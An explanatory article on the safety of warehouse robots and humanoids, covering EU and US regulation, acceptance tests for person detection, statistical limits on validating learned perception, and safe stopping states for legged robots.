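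A manual reset and a start are separate actions. By resetting, a person confirms that the danger zone is clear, and the safety layer will then accept a start command. The control standard ISO 13849-1 requires the reset button to be outside the danger zone, with a good view of it. Otherwise someone could reset the robot while a colleague is still behind it.

The Machinery Regulation has similar rules for the start control. It must be outside the danger zone, with exceptions such as the handheld unit used to program a robot. From there, the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in danger, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is. If neither is possible, the machine must first give a warning signal, and people must have time to get away or prevent the start. Mobile machinery has to give this warning only for reversing, so a picker standing in front of a stationary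 vehicle depends mainly on the vehicle's sensors.

A machine must not start unexpectedly when power or a network connection returns after a failure. If a fleet of AMRs stops because the warehouse has lost its wireless network, the vehicles can't resume when the signal returns unless they can establish that moving is safe.

### Driverless vehicles and their supervisors

The European Union's old machinery directive had no specific rules for driverless vehicles. The EU now defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions in its working area without an operator's permanent interaction. Depending on the risk assessment, it must work in an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. An enclosed zone is rarely practical on a shared warehouse floor, so the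 vehicle needs detection devices.

A mobile robot's brakes must be adequate for every load, speed, floor and gradient that the manufacturer allows. The general rules on stopping don't apply to travel, so a mobile manipulator's wheels come under the braking rules while its arm comes under the general ones. The arm may stay powered during an operational stop only if the control system monitors and maintains the stop.

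Where relevant, the vehicle must also have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely. The vehicle must not be able to operate when that function is inactive. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, but must receive an alert when an unforeseen or dangerous situation requires action.

The supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the vehicle, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. She may do so only when the vehicle's protective devices are working and she can see its movement and working area, directly or through cameras. The vehicle must keep performing its own safety functions whatever she orders.

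Suppose the mobile manipulator stops at the loose film and sends an alert. If the cameras give the supervisor a clear view, she can send the vehicle to a safe spot, but the supervisory function doesn't allow her to take over the arm and pull the film away. Someone who guides a machine by remote control counts as a driver, and different rules apply. A remote-controlled machine has to stop automatically if, among other things, the driver loses control or an expected confirmation signal doesn't arrive in time.

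Under the Regulation, a control system fault or power failure must not cause the machine to drop a piece it is holding, and the manufacturer must take precautions against falling objects in general. These provisions do not require the robot to detect that a small item has slipped from its gripper, or to find it.

### Learned safety components and the AI Act

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists products that need special assessment procedures. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. An independent body must assess these. Conventional devices for detecting people are in Part B, where a manufacturer can do the assessment itself if it fully follows the relevant harmonised standards.

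The European Union puts a product category in Part A if its inherent risk is serious and another factor applies, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertain methods of risk assessment. A system that uses machine learning to detect people fits that description well. DGUV observed that the general control standard has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A detector that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a network does if the supplier trained it once and then fixed its parameters. Its behaviour doesn't evolve in service, but it is just as hard to inspect. Suppliers have a commercial reason to argue that such a network falls outside Part A.

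Neither a machine nor its operators may change a control system's settings in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. A robot may therefore learn a better grasp, but it must not learn to shrink its protective field to get more done. The camera system of Bajrami and colleagues avoids this problem because it only proposes changes. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space, record data on its safety decisions, and allow people to correct it at any time.

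The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of requirements for AI with a safety function in a machine. The EU changed this in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), part of a package of simplifications known as the digital omnibus. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the change as exempting machinery from direct application of the AI Act.

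The Commission must instead add the requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2028. This is according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. A manufacturer should then need only one conformity assessment rather than two, though EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the delegated act contains.

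The Machinery Regulation could therefore apply without the detailed AI requirements for more than 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028. Its own safety requirements apply in full during that time. The Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet, but manufacturers may use those under the AI Act where they cover the same subjects.

The omnibus negotiations also narrowed what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. Under the compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an AI system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people. Systems used solely for automation or performance optimisation don't count. This sensibly excludes a model that chooses where to grip a tote. But a supplier could also exclude software that steers a vehicle around people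 by describing it as a way to avoid delays. The Machinery Regulation's definition makes this harder because it depends on whether the function serves a protective measure and whether its failure could increase the risk.

### Workplace law in the United States

US law regulates robot safety through the employer. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no regulation specifically for robots, but its general rules on machine guarding apply to them.

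None of these rules prescribes a separation distance, a performance level or a way of restarting an AMR. R15.06 and R15.08 cover such matters but are voluntary. In a dispute, OSHA can still use an industry standard as evidence that employers knew of a hazard and had a practical way to reduce it. An employer who ignores R15.08 hasn't broken the law by doing so, but may struggle to justify that decision after an accident.

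The US rule on hazardous energy, known as lockout/tagout, requires workers to isolate a machine from its power and secure it against being switched on before they repair, clear or otherwise service it, if an unexpected start could injure them. The rule exempts minor, routine work during normal production if other measures protect the worker effectively. Retrieving a dropped item from under a stopped arm may qualify, depending on how routine the job is and what keeps the arm still. A protective stop alone is weak protection, because the robot may restart when its sensors detect that the zone is clear.

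### What conformity shows

A CE marking on a robot is the manufacturer's declaration that the robot meets EU requirements. EU-OSHA explains that high-risk products need independent assessment. Annex I doesn't list ordinary robot arms or AMRs, so for most of them the manufacturer checks compliance itself. The manufacturer must still assess the risks, document the design and answer to the authorities. A buyer who finds ISO 10218 or ISO 3691-4 in the declaration knows which measures to expect.

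The declaration doesn't include an injury rate. If a machine meets every safety requirement but still endangers people, EU law obliges national authorities to make the company remove the risk, withdraw the product or recall it. If the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the Regulation requires it to come as close as possible.

EU member states must send the Commission data on accidents and serious near misses involving the machine categories in Annex I, so that it can decide which machines need stricter assessment. They report on other categories only if they are concerned that one is missing from the list. Ordinary robot arms and autonomous mobile robots aren't on it, so the law doesn't require a routine count of the injuries they cause.

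Conformity covers competent recovery even less. The closest provision in the Regulation is a general requirement to limit the need for operators to intervene, and to make any unavoidable intervention easy and safe. It sets no maximum number of interventions, so a vehicle that needs help forty times a shift can carry the same marking as one that needs it once.

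## Acceptance tests, and whether they can cover learned perception

A manufacturer who declares that a vehicle conforms to ISO 3691-4 must support this with tests on a real truck. The current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), has separate clauses for testing person detection, stability, structure and dynamic behaviour. These tests can expose faults that calculations miss, such as brakes weaker than their data sheet states, but they cover only a few prescribed situations.

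### Test bodies in the path

Tests usually use a cylinder to represent a person. Norcross, Bostelman and Falco (2015), in *Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe two. One is 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long and lies across the vehicle's path. The other is 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm tall and stands upright. Both sizes appear in the US vehicle standard, ANSI/ITSDF B56.5, and in EN 1525, the European standard that preceded ISO 3691-4. The standards don't explain what the cylinders represent, but Norcross et al. assume that the first is a torso or upper leg and the second a lower leg.

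In a stopping test, engineers load the truck and let it drive towards a cylinder placed in its path. ISO defines the path as the area that the truck and its load sweep through, so a cylinder near the edge is as valid a test as one in the middle. B56.5 describes tests at 50% and 100% of rated speed, according to ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017).

The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland explains in *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) that ISO 3691-4 has two type tests, A and B. The truck must stop before any rigid part of the truck or its load touches a stationary person. The older EN 1525 only required the detection system to generate a signal that would let the brakes stop the truck, so a truck with a good scanner and poor brakes could arguably meet that clause. Under the newer wording, testers must assess everything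 from detection to stopping, and both person detection and brake control must reach performance level (PL) d.

These tests use a stationary person. TÜV Rheinland lists people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path as outside the standard's scope. The picker at the blind corner is such a case, so the vehicle could pass both tests and still be moving at 1 m/s when she stepped in front of it. The standard also excludes severe conditions such as freezers. In some marked hazard zones, a site may mute the detection completely if the truck keeps to 0.3 m/s and has enough clearance.

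### Measuring contact

Some driverless vehicles still rely on a bumper that triggers a stop when it hits something. B56.5 limits the bumper's force to 134 newtons, while EN 1525 allows up to 750 newtons to trigger it against the lying cylinder and 250 against the upright one. Draft limits for robot arms at the time allowed 210 newtons of clamping force on a person's back and 140 on the lower leg. Norcross and colleagues point out that neither vehicle standard cites biomechanical research for its figures.

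They built a rig to measure these forces, with a steel tube in front of a load cell (an electronic force sensor). In the first version, friction in the tube's slides absorbed part of the force, so the reading depended on how high the bumper struck. They switched to two load cells and added the readings. Then they found that the tube leaned half a millimetre for every 10 cm of height, enough to change a reading by about 15 newtons when the impact was 20 cm off centre.

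The plastic bumper that Norcross and colleagues tested stayed well below the limits in head-on collisions, but its switch didn't detect collisions at angles of more than about 30 degrees. When the tube struck from the side within 10 cm of the vehicle's body, the bumper didn't trigger within the rig's load limit. They recommend testing the switch at different angles and speeds, because this bumper would have passed if it had only been tested head-on.

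ISO 10218-2:2025 requires force and pressure measurements for robot arms. The tester fixes an instrument where the arm could hit or trap someone, runs the real program, and records the initial peak and the force that remains. The instrument is typically a load cell behind a spring that imitates the stiffness of a body part, with a pressure-sensitive film on top. The choice of spring matters because a hand is much stiffer than a belly. By the stiffness values in the draft that Norcross and colleagues reproduce, pressing 2 mm further adds 20 newtons on the belly and 150 on the hand.

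The film is necessary because a sharp edge can exert high pressure even when the force is low. A force of 50 newtons through a corner with an area of 0.25 square centimetres exerts the same pressure as 800 newtons spread over 4 square centimetres. The results hold for only one combination of tool, workpiece and program, so an integrator who fits a new gripper has to measure again.

### Breaking things on purpose

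Stopping and force tests normally use a machine with no faults. In fault injection, engineers cause a fault on purpose and check how the robot responds. They might cut one of the scanner's two output wires, hold a contactor closed so that it can't interrupt the power, or cover the scanner's window. The robot should stop, and it shouldn't restart until someone has repaired the fault.

Mobile robots also depend on radio links. ASTM International, a US-based standards organisation, has a practice for deliberately impairing driverless vehicles' communications (listed among the related documents in ASTM, 2021). Testers can use it to find out what a vehicle does if it loses contact with the fleet software halfway across a junction. Fault injection works well when engineers can list the important faults in advance, but listing them is the main difficulty with learned software.

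### What the ASTM and NIST methods measure

ASTM's committee F45 writes test methods for driverless vehicles. The methods mostly measure performance and leave the buyer to decide what is good enough.

The grid-video method deals with an obstacle that appears inside the vehicle's stopping distance. The vehicle will hit it, so the test measures how much kinetic energy the vehicle loses before impact. The vehicle at the blind corner slows from 1.5 to about 1.0 m/s before the picker reaches its path. Because kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed, this removes a little over half of the vehicle's energy. The result doesn't show whether the load stayed on or whether the vehicle could have steered around her.

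For tests with ordinary obstacles, ASTM (2022) specifies a set of objects with features known to interrupt driverless vehicles. The set includes a pallet, a ladder, a chair, a cart, a cable cover, forklift tines, and the two cylinders and a flat plate from B56.5. Many of these are hard for a scanner to detect if it sweeps a single plane. The tines of a parked forklift may lie below that plane, and the scanner may detect only the four thin legs of a chair. Testers record the model and serial number of each object so that others can repeat the test exactly.

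NIST has also experimented with moving targets and detours. In *Standard Test Procedures and Metrics Development for Automated Guided Vehicle Safety Standards*, Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues (2012) measured moving test pieces from a vehicle and compared the results with the pieces' true positions. In *New AGV Capabilities are Safety Driven*, Bostelman and Shackleford (2014) demonstrated two ways for an industrial vehicle to detect and avoid obstacles, using its stock controller and an additional planning algorithm. They measured the vehicle's performance with a laser tracker.

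Avoidance tests of this kind come closest to measuring recovery, but the stopping tests don't include them. A vehicle that stops correctly in front of a cylinder passes, even if it then waits until someone carries the cylinder away or takes a very poor detour.

### From cylinders to people

A laser scanner measures the distance to a surface and doesn't need to recognise a person, so if it reliably detects a 70 mm cylinder at shin height, it will probably detect a shin, provided the trousers reflect enough light. A cylinder is a poor test of a camera system that has learned what people look like. The system may correctly ignore the cylinder and still detect every worker, or it may detect the cylinder and miss a worker crouching at the bottom shelf with a tote in her arms.

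Researchers and standards committees have tried to make test bodies more like people. The B56.5 committee considered adding one in human form, according to Bostelman, Hong and Eastman in *Safety and Performance Standard Developments for Automated Guided Vehicles*. For a park-cleaning robot, *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) represents a squatting person with a cylinder 50 cm high and 30 cm across, covered in denim or molleton, a soft cotton fabric. The fabric tests how clothing affects a laser scanner, but the cylinder still doesn't look like a person.

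Another approach is to test whether a robot can detect people before testing whether it stops. ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), a British procedure for farm robots, requires a robot to pass two person-detection tests, one offline and one live, before it drives towards human and non-human obstacles.

The most detailed procedure of this kind is for construction and farm machines. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) applies to camera systems that distinguish people from objects and warn of people nearby. A test person between 1.50 and 1.90 m tall stands or kneels in at least 20 positions around the machine, facing towards, away from or sideways to the sensor. They do this once in a high-visibility vest and helmet and once without. In at least 10 further positions, a pillar or board hides about a third of their body. The system must detect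 the person and give a warning every time.

The same procedure also uses a cylinder, 40 to 50 cm across and up to a metre high, but here the system must not report it as a person, even with a high-visibility vest on it. A scanner that stops for any obstacle would fail this part. A camera system that passed this part might still fail the truck test.

These trials represent a real worker much better than a steel tube does. But the machine is stationary, the weather is clear, and the test ends with a warning, so it doesn't show that a moving machine would stop in time. The number of trials is also small. If the person repeats every required pose in both outfits, the unconcealed part comes to at least 86 trials. Even if those 86 were a random sample of encounters at work, a system that misses 3.4% of people would have a 5% chance of passing all of them.

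### Three million hours

The calculation behind that figure also applies to hours of operation. Suppose a safety function fails dangerously at a constant rate λ per hour, and failures are independent. The probability of no failures in n hours is

$$P = e^{-\lambda n}$$

If n hours pass without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which this would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting P to 0.05 gives λn = 3.0, so

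$$\lambda_{95} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show by operation alone that the rate of dangerous failures is below one per million hours, the upper limit for PL d, a manufacturer needs about 3 million hours without such a failure. The table shows how long this takes with 100 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year.

| Rate to rule out, per hour | Hours without a dangerous failure | Time for 100 robots |
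|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (worse edge of PL b) | 300,000 | 6 months |
| 3 in a million (worse edge of PL c) | 1 million | 20 months |
| 1 in a million (worse edge of PL d) | 3 million | 5 years |
| 1 in 10 million (worse edge of PL e) | 30 million | 50 years |

A single dangerous failure raises the requirement for PL d from 3 million hours to 4.7 million, or nearly eight years.

Five years might be feasible for a large supplier if the software stayed the same, but learned software rarely does. If the supplier retrains the network every three months and can't show that the old results still apply, each version accumulates only 150,000 hours. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be one in 50,000 hours, which is in the range of PL a.

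The hours also have to include encounters with people. Driving down an empty aisle all night doesn't test whether a robot's detector misses people. And when the detector does miss someone, that person may step aside in time, so nobody records a failure.

Simulation and recorded video can supply many more trials, but video frames of the same few workers aren't independent tests. Simulated people also have to share the features of real people that cause the network to make errors, and the developers may not know which features those are.

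### Why conventional devices don't need those hours

Engineers calculate a new safety scanner's failure rate from data on its parts, the way it combines them and the faults its self-tests can find, rather than by watching it run for 3 million hours before it is sold.

In a simplified example, a protection system has two channels, and each fails dangerously once in 50 years on average, or about 2.3 times in a million hours. A self-test compares them every day and stops the robot if they differ. The robot loses its protection only if both channels fail on the same day, which would happen about once in eight billion hours if the failures were independent. In practice, shared causes such as an overheated cabinet matter much more. If 2% of failures disable both channels at once, the system fails dangerously about once in 22 million hours.

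The 2% is partly a judgement, so the result is less certain than it looks. But engineers can support that figure by separating the cables, using different components and injecting faults. They also know roughly how relays, wires and processors fail, and can observe those failures by running many cheap parts until they wear out.

These methods still work for the chip that runs a neural network, but not for the network's mistakes, because the network can run exactly as designed on a working chip and still fail to detect a kneeling picker. Running a second copy doesn't help, because both copies will make the same mistake on the same image. Comparing their outputs won't reveal it, and the proportion of failures they share rises from 2% to 100%. Two different networks might disagree more often, but if they learned from similar images, nobody can assume that they rarely fail together. Combining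 a camera with a laser scanner is more promising because the two fail for different physical reasons.

MIT PSAS's *Runtime Safety Engineering* (2026), a presentation on AI-based mobile robots, argues that classical safety standards make three assumptions that don't hold for learning-based robots deployed in very large numbers: that designers specify all behaviour in advance, that they can list the faults, and that validation happens once. It recommends STPA, a method that looks for unsafe commands, including those that occur when no component has failed. For a mobile manipulator, one such command might be "resume driving" while a picker is kneeling beside the wheels. STPA is a better way to find the hazards, but it doesn't produce a failure rate for the network.

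The third assumption fits retraining especially poorly. When a supplier modifies a product that has already passed, DGUV Test examines only the differences. That is sensible for a new mounting bracket, but retraining may change most of a network's parameters, and nobody can say which poses or lighting conditions are affected without testing them again.

### Should AI have a safety function?

One answer to whether acceptance tests can cover learned perception is no. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, published in July 2026, accepts AI for navigation and routing but calls for an independent safety layer with defined, verifiable logic. It argues that an AI-based safety system has no true fail-safe because nobody fully understands how it will behave in every situation. Michael Bearman, who wrote the article, knows the industry and has a stake in it. SupplyChainBrain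 introduced him as chief administrative officer of Vecna Robotics, which makes warehouse robots.

Bearman first argues that the safety layer must work even when the navigation software is wrong. This is convincing, but it doesn't exclude a learned person detector with its own hardware and sensors. Only his second argument, that learned behaviour is unpredictable in unusual cases, counts against any learned detector.

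Simple logic can also miss hazards, though these gaps are easier to find. Bearman describes a 2018 accident at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. In his account, the robot did what its designers intended, but the safety system didn't account for the cargo. He uses the case to argue for risk assessments at each site. It also shows that verifiable logic doesn't protect against a hazard that nobody has specified.

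NVIDIA takes the opposite approach with Halos for Robotics. It includes the IGX Thor computer, a bridge that connects the sensors, and safety applications that can use external cameras, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (2026).

NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* describes "outside-in" agents, AI programs that monitor an area through cameras on the building and supervise several robots at once. An agent slows or stops a robot when someone enters a protected area and allows higher speeds when the area is clear. NVIDIA expects fewer false stops and better protection.

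Cameras must be more reliable if they can let a robot speed up than if they can only slow it down. If a learned detector can only add stops to those of a conventional scanner, missing a person makes the robot no more dangerous than it was without the cameras, as long as workers don't start to rely on them. Its mistakes mainly waste time. If the detector can also permit a higher speed, every missed person is a potential dangerous failure. If a camera at the blind corner wrongly reported that the side aisle was empty and let the vehicle drive at 1.5 m/s instead of 0.49, the original collision could happen again. One camera system supervising many robots could also make the same mistake for all of them.

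The first use is easy to defend today because the scanner and brakes still control stopping. The second would require evidence from the supplier that the whole chain of camera, network, radio link and brakes meets the required performance level. Bearman is right that this is very hard to show for learned perception, but his arguments don't justify saying "never".

### What inspectors have approved

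NVIDIA writes that TÜV Rheinland has successfully inspected a "safety concept" for an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Cameras monitor the trailer and the loading dock, and the forklift runs at full speed only when no worker is in the area. A concept inspection normally examines whether a planned design could meet the relevant requirements if built properly. It comes before approval of a component, such as a camera unit with a stated performance level, and well before approval of a finished forklift.

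The same page also refers more broadly to solutions "developed, tested, and inspected by TÜV Rheinland". The only specific example is the forklift concept, and NVIDIA doesn't give a performance level for it, but a buyer could easily take the broader wording to mean a certified product.

The Halos inspection lab can cause similar confusion. Its accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board covers the lab's competence to inspect and doesn't approve any robot. According to SiliconANGLE, the lab will help partners prepare for certification by bodies such as TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and UL Solutions. Agility's Digit, the first robot due to use parts of Halos, did not receive a safety certificate with the June 2026 launch. Hannover Messe suggests that buyers ask suppliers how they test edge cases and document changes to their AI models, but buyers can't get either answer for the delivered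 robot from a concept inspection.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report from 2024, discusses both using AI inside a safety function and using conventional safety functions to protect people from AI-controlled equipment. A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a detector against it. ISO and IEC have since worked on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to add requirements.

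In *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, Hawkins proposes combining system safety engineering and AI assurance in a single safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a learned person detector, that argument could draw on the scanner's calculated failure rate, trials with kneeling and half-hidden people, and strict limits on where the robot may drive. The supplier would have to review the argument after every retraining, and would need much stronger evidence to let the detector allow faster driving than to let it stop the robot.

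## When stopping is itself dangerous

Letting a learned detector trigger extra stops is easy to justify if each stop leaves the robot harmless. A vehicle stopped in an aisle is usually harmless, but a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on someone, a gripper can drop its load, and an arm that freezes at the wrong moment can pin a worker against a rack.

### Loads, trapped people and half-finished jobs

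A vacuum gripper holds a box by suction, so the box may fall if the pump loses power, whereas a gripper held closed by a spring keeps its grip. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, cites existing guidance that loss of power shouldn't lead to loss of load or unexpected motion.

A raised load is a hazard even when the robot has a good grip on it. Suppose an arm makes a protective stop with a 15 kg tote two metres up, and the picker ducks underneath to see what is wrong. The arm was right to stop when she approached, but she depends on its grip and brakes for as long as it holds the tote above her. Once she has moved away, the robot should lower the tote before anyone starts looking for the fault.

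If an arm has pinned someone, cutting the power usually applies the brakes, which may keep the arm pressed against the person. Rescuers need a way to back the arm off or release its brakes by hand, though a released joint can sag further onto the person. They also need to know the procedure. In 1981 a robot arm crushed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026), a popular history, his colleagues didn't know how to switch it off and could only watch until someone managed to. The arm still had power, so the case supports training people in rescue but isn't evidence that stopping a robot is dangerous.

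Half-finished jobs create more varied hazards. An arm that has pushed a tote halfway onto a shelf may be the only thing holding the tote up. If the arm freezes, the tote stays in place, but if a worker then resets the robot and the arm returns to its home position, the tote falls.

### The energy of a falling humanoid

A standing humanoid stores energy simply by being upright. If an 80 kg robot falls and its centre of mass drops 0.8 m, it releases

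$$E = mgh = 80 \times 9.81 \times 0.8 \approx 630 \text{ joules}$$

The same robot walking at 1 m/s has only 40 joules of kinetic energy. A 560 kg vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s also has about 630 joules, but its brakes remove that energy when it stops, whereas cutting the humanoid's power releases its energy as it falls.

According to Prather and Keller, the average humanoid weighs 66 kg and is 163 cm tall. If its joints locked and it toppled like a uniform rod, the top would hit the floor at about 6.9 m/s. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall would take about 1.2 seconds. A person in the way wouldn't necessarily absorb all the energy, because some of it would go into the floor and the robot's own structure. Prather and Keller point out that the existing limits for safe contact with people apply to single robot arms, and that nobody knows what the limits for humanoids should be.

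### Why a power cut can't be the default

A category 0 stop cuts the power, but the brakes can still hold an arm that is bolted to the floor. For a humanoid, however, Prather and Keller write that engineers must assume a locked pose is unstable.

A category 2 stop keeps the power on, so the robot can stay on its feet as long as its sensors, balance software and motors work. But it has to keep making small movements to balance. A safety layer that checked for any movement would trip on each of these corrections, so it would have to distinguish them from the start of a step.

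Category 1 comes closest to a sensible default. The robot stops walking, lowers itself into a pose that needs no power, and only then switches off. A power cut still has to be available as a last resort, for instance if the balance software has failed and the robot is flailing next to someone. But a person who presses a button on the robot's body is standing well inside the area it could fall on.

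Getting down safely also blurs the split between the task layer and the safety layer, because the balance software now performs a safety function despite its complexity. Prather and Keller argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of such a function, because success depends on the robot's posture, the floor and whatever has just pushed it, so a robot can fall even when no component has failed.

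Suppose a humanoid has to make an emergency descent once every 100 hours and succeeds 99% of the time. It falls once in 10,000 hours, which is the highest rate allowed by PL a, the least demanding level. It would have to succeed 9,999 times out of 10,000 to meet the PL d limit of one fall in a million hours. Showing this by trial alone would take about 30,000 descents without a fall, by the rule of three. The trials would also have to resemble the falls that happen at work.

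### Kneeling, folding, wheels and distance

Prather and Keller's report includes a scale for what a robot does after a fault, an emergency stop or a loss of power. The scale is an example for future committees, not a requirement. The last column of the table below adds what each response depends on.

| Level | Response | What has to work after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to everything | Nothing |
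| 1 | Apply the brakes | Brakes |
| 2 | Curl up, whatever is nearby | Joints and their power supply |
| 3 | Check the surroundings, then move to a safe state | Sensors, planning, balance and joints |
| 3-1 | As level 3, even after the main power fails | The same, on reserve power |
| 4 | Always move so that a failure would endanger nobody | Nothing, if the planning beforehand was right |

Up to level 3-1, each higher level protects people better but requires more of the robot to work just after part of it has failed. Level 4 avoids this by having the robot prepare before a failure. For example, it could lean so that it would collapse away from the nearest person, though this helps little when people are on both sides.

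These answers all rest mostly on expert judgement and design arguments. Makers of humanoid robots say they know of no one the robots have seriously hurt or killed, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. But the robots are only starting to enter workplaces, and the report describes one group of them that works inside a Plexiglas cage.

If the robot kneels or sits under control, lowering its centre of mass by 0.4 m, only half of the 630 joules remains to be released in a fall. Reserve power shouldn't be the obstacle. Even if the joints drew a kilowatt for two seconds, the descent would use about 0.6 watt-hours, a small fraction of a phone battery's capacity. The hard part is keeping the sensors, software and motors working throughout. The movement can also cause harm, since the robot's knees come forward as it kneels and a picker may be crouching there. Safety standards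 commonly forbid a stop from introducing new hazards, and Prather and Keller note that recoiling or shifting weight to avoid a fall may do so.

The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot, 4NE1, that weighs 80 kg (176 pounds). Its founder, David Reger, says that if the robot detects a problem such as an unresponsive knee, it tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This is the maker's account, and Mint's report gives no test results, such as impact forces or how often the collapse goes to plan. Folding would shrink the area in danger, but much of the energy of the fall would still be released there. If the knee in Reger's example has seized straight, that leg can't fold, and the robot may tip over instead.

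Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics of its long-armed robots in a wheeled base. Co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the result "will not fall", which is fair for a robot standing still with a light load but too strong as a general claim. A wheeled robot tips forward if it brakes harder than gd/h, where g is gravitational acceleration, d is the horizontal distance from the robot's centre of mass to its front wheels, and h is that centre's height. With d at 0.3 m and h at 0.4 m, the limit is 7.4 m/s². If the robot lifts a heavy tote and reaches forward, so that d falls to 0.2 m and h rises to 0.8 m, the limit drops to about 2.5 m/s², and a hard stop could exceed it.

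Still, this is the most convincing answer for a flat warehouse floor, because designers can calculate when the robot would tip and limit its speed and reach accordingly. Many jobs don't need legs. SA Instrumentation & Control's *Bringing physical AI to the factory floor* (2026) describes a trial of a wheeled humanoid, HMND 01, at a Siemens factory in Erlangen. By the companies' own figures, it moved 60 totes an hour and succeeded in over 90% of its picks and placements. But a wheeled robot can't climb stairs or step over a pallet.

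**Keeping people away.** Prather and Keller suggest a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, extended in its direction of travel. If someone enters it, the robot keeps both feet on the ground and stands practically still. They offer this as an illustration, not a recommendation, and the radius is too small for someone walking towards the robot. If the robot takes 1.2 seconds to fall, a picker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.9 m in that time. To stay clear of a 1.63 m robot, she would have to be about 3.6 m away when it began to fall, which is more room than most warehouse aisles have. She would have to be further away if the robot was carrying something in outstretched arms.

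Prather and Keller also mention soft surfaces, airbags and overhead gantries in hazardous areas. A gantry can catch the robot only where one is installed, so relying on gantries removes much of the reason for using legs.

### The missing standard

Existing safety standards don't fully cover robots that balance. According to *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice of a proposed standard from the British standards body BSI, ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, doesn't cover industrial settings. The American R15.08-1 doesn't exclude legged robots, but according to Prather and Keller it covers only instability caused by a load that is too heavy or too far out.

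ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a humanoid that somebody steers remotely the whole time. Part 1 deals with the robot, and Part 2 will deal with integrating it into a workplace.

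ISO had started consulting on a committee draft by June 2026. The requirements can still change, because a wider round of comments and voting has to follow. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025, and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and aim to publish around May 2028. Its source is Carole Franklin, who heads standards development at the US trade association A3. Work on a parallel European version began in January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN.

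The committee must decide what counts as a safe state for a robot that can't just switch off, which movements the robot may make to reach it, and how far away people must be. It must also decide how to test and grade the balance software. In September 2025 Prather and Keller found no test methods for validating balance as a safety function. They propose a fall recovery test, in which testers destabilise the robot and record its success rate, recovery time, impact forces and final pose. They admit that good results in set tests don't prove good performance at work.

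*Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026), a Russian news article, reports the publication of the first international standard for testing how well legged robots move, including on stairs, slopes and obstacles. The standard narrows a related gap by helping buyers compare robots, but a robot that climbs stairs well can still crush someone when its battery fails.

Sources also disagree about how specific the new standard should be. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, favours defining safety outcomes and letting manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Prather and Keller want specific, descriptive requirements, and complain that current ones are so loose that they don't even set a target success rate for detecting people. The two views are compatible if each outcome comes with a number and a test.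 Without those, each manufacturer would decide for itself what counts as "sufficient stability", roughly as happens now.

### An exit for every stage

Half-finished jobs are a problem for robots of every shape. In *Physical AI Safety*, an article published in November in the trade magazine Automation World, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) notes that a physical action isn't atomic, meaning it can end halfway and leave a hazard behind. He proposes that automation teams define approved exit states for when someone withdraws a robot's permission to act mid-task.

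For a mobile manipulator putting a tote on a shelf, the plan might look like this:

| Stage when permission ends | Possible exit |
|---|---|
| Arm moving towards the tote, empty | Stop and hold still |
| Tote lifted clear of the vehicle | Lower it back onto the vehicle |
| Tote halfway onto the shelf | Push it in until the shelf supports it, then let go |
| Tote on the shelf, gripper closed | Let go and withdraw the arm |

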